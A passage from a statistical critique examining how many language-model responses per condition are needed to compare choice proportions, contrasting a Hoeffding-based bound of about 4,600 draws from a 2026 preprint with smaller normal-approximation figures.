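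The largest figure comes from Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, a preprint without peer review about replacing human participants with language models. It is the number of responses per condition that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.05 in the difference between two of four conditions:

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(4 \times 4/0.05)}{0.05^2} \approx 4{,}600$$

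Yang derives the figure of 4,616 draws from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of responses between 0 and 1. The derivation also allows for the errors in the two conditions both being as large as possible and in opposite directions. Under the usual normal approximation, about 770 draws per condition are enough for one pair, or about 1,390 if all six pairs must meet the target together. Most of the 4,616 draws therefore go toward a guarantee that yes-or-no answers hardly need in samples of this size.

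The sample sizes in the four papers were not chosen for comparing two choice tables, and even the largest is far too small for a close comparison. With 4,616 independent draws per state, an experimenter would confirm only about 8% of the time that the photograph ranks above the sensor log.
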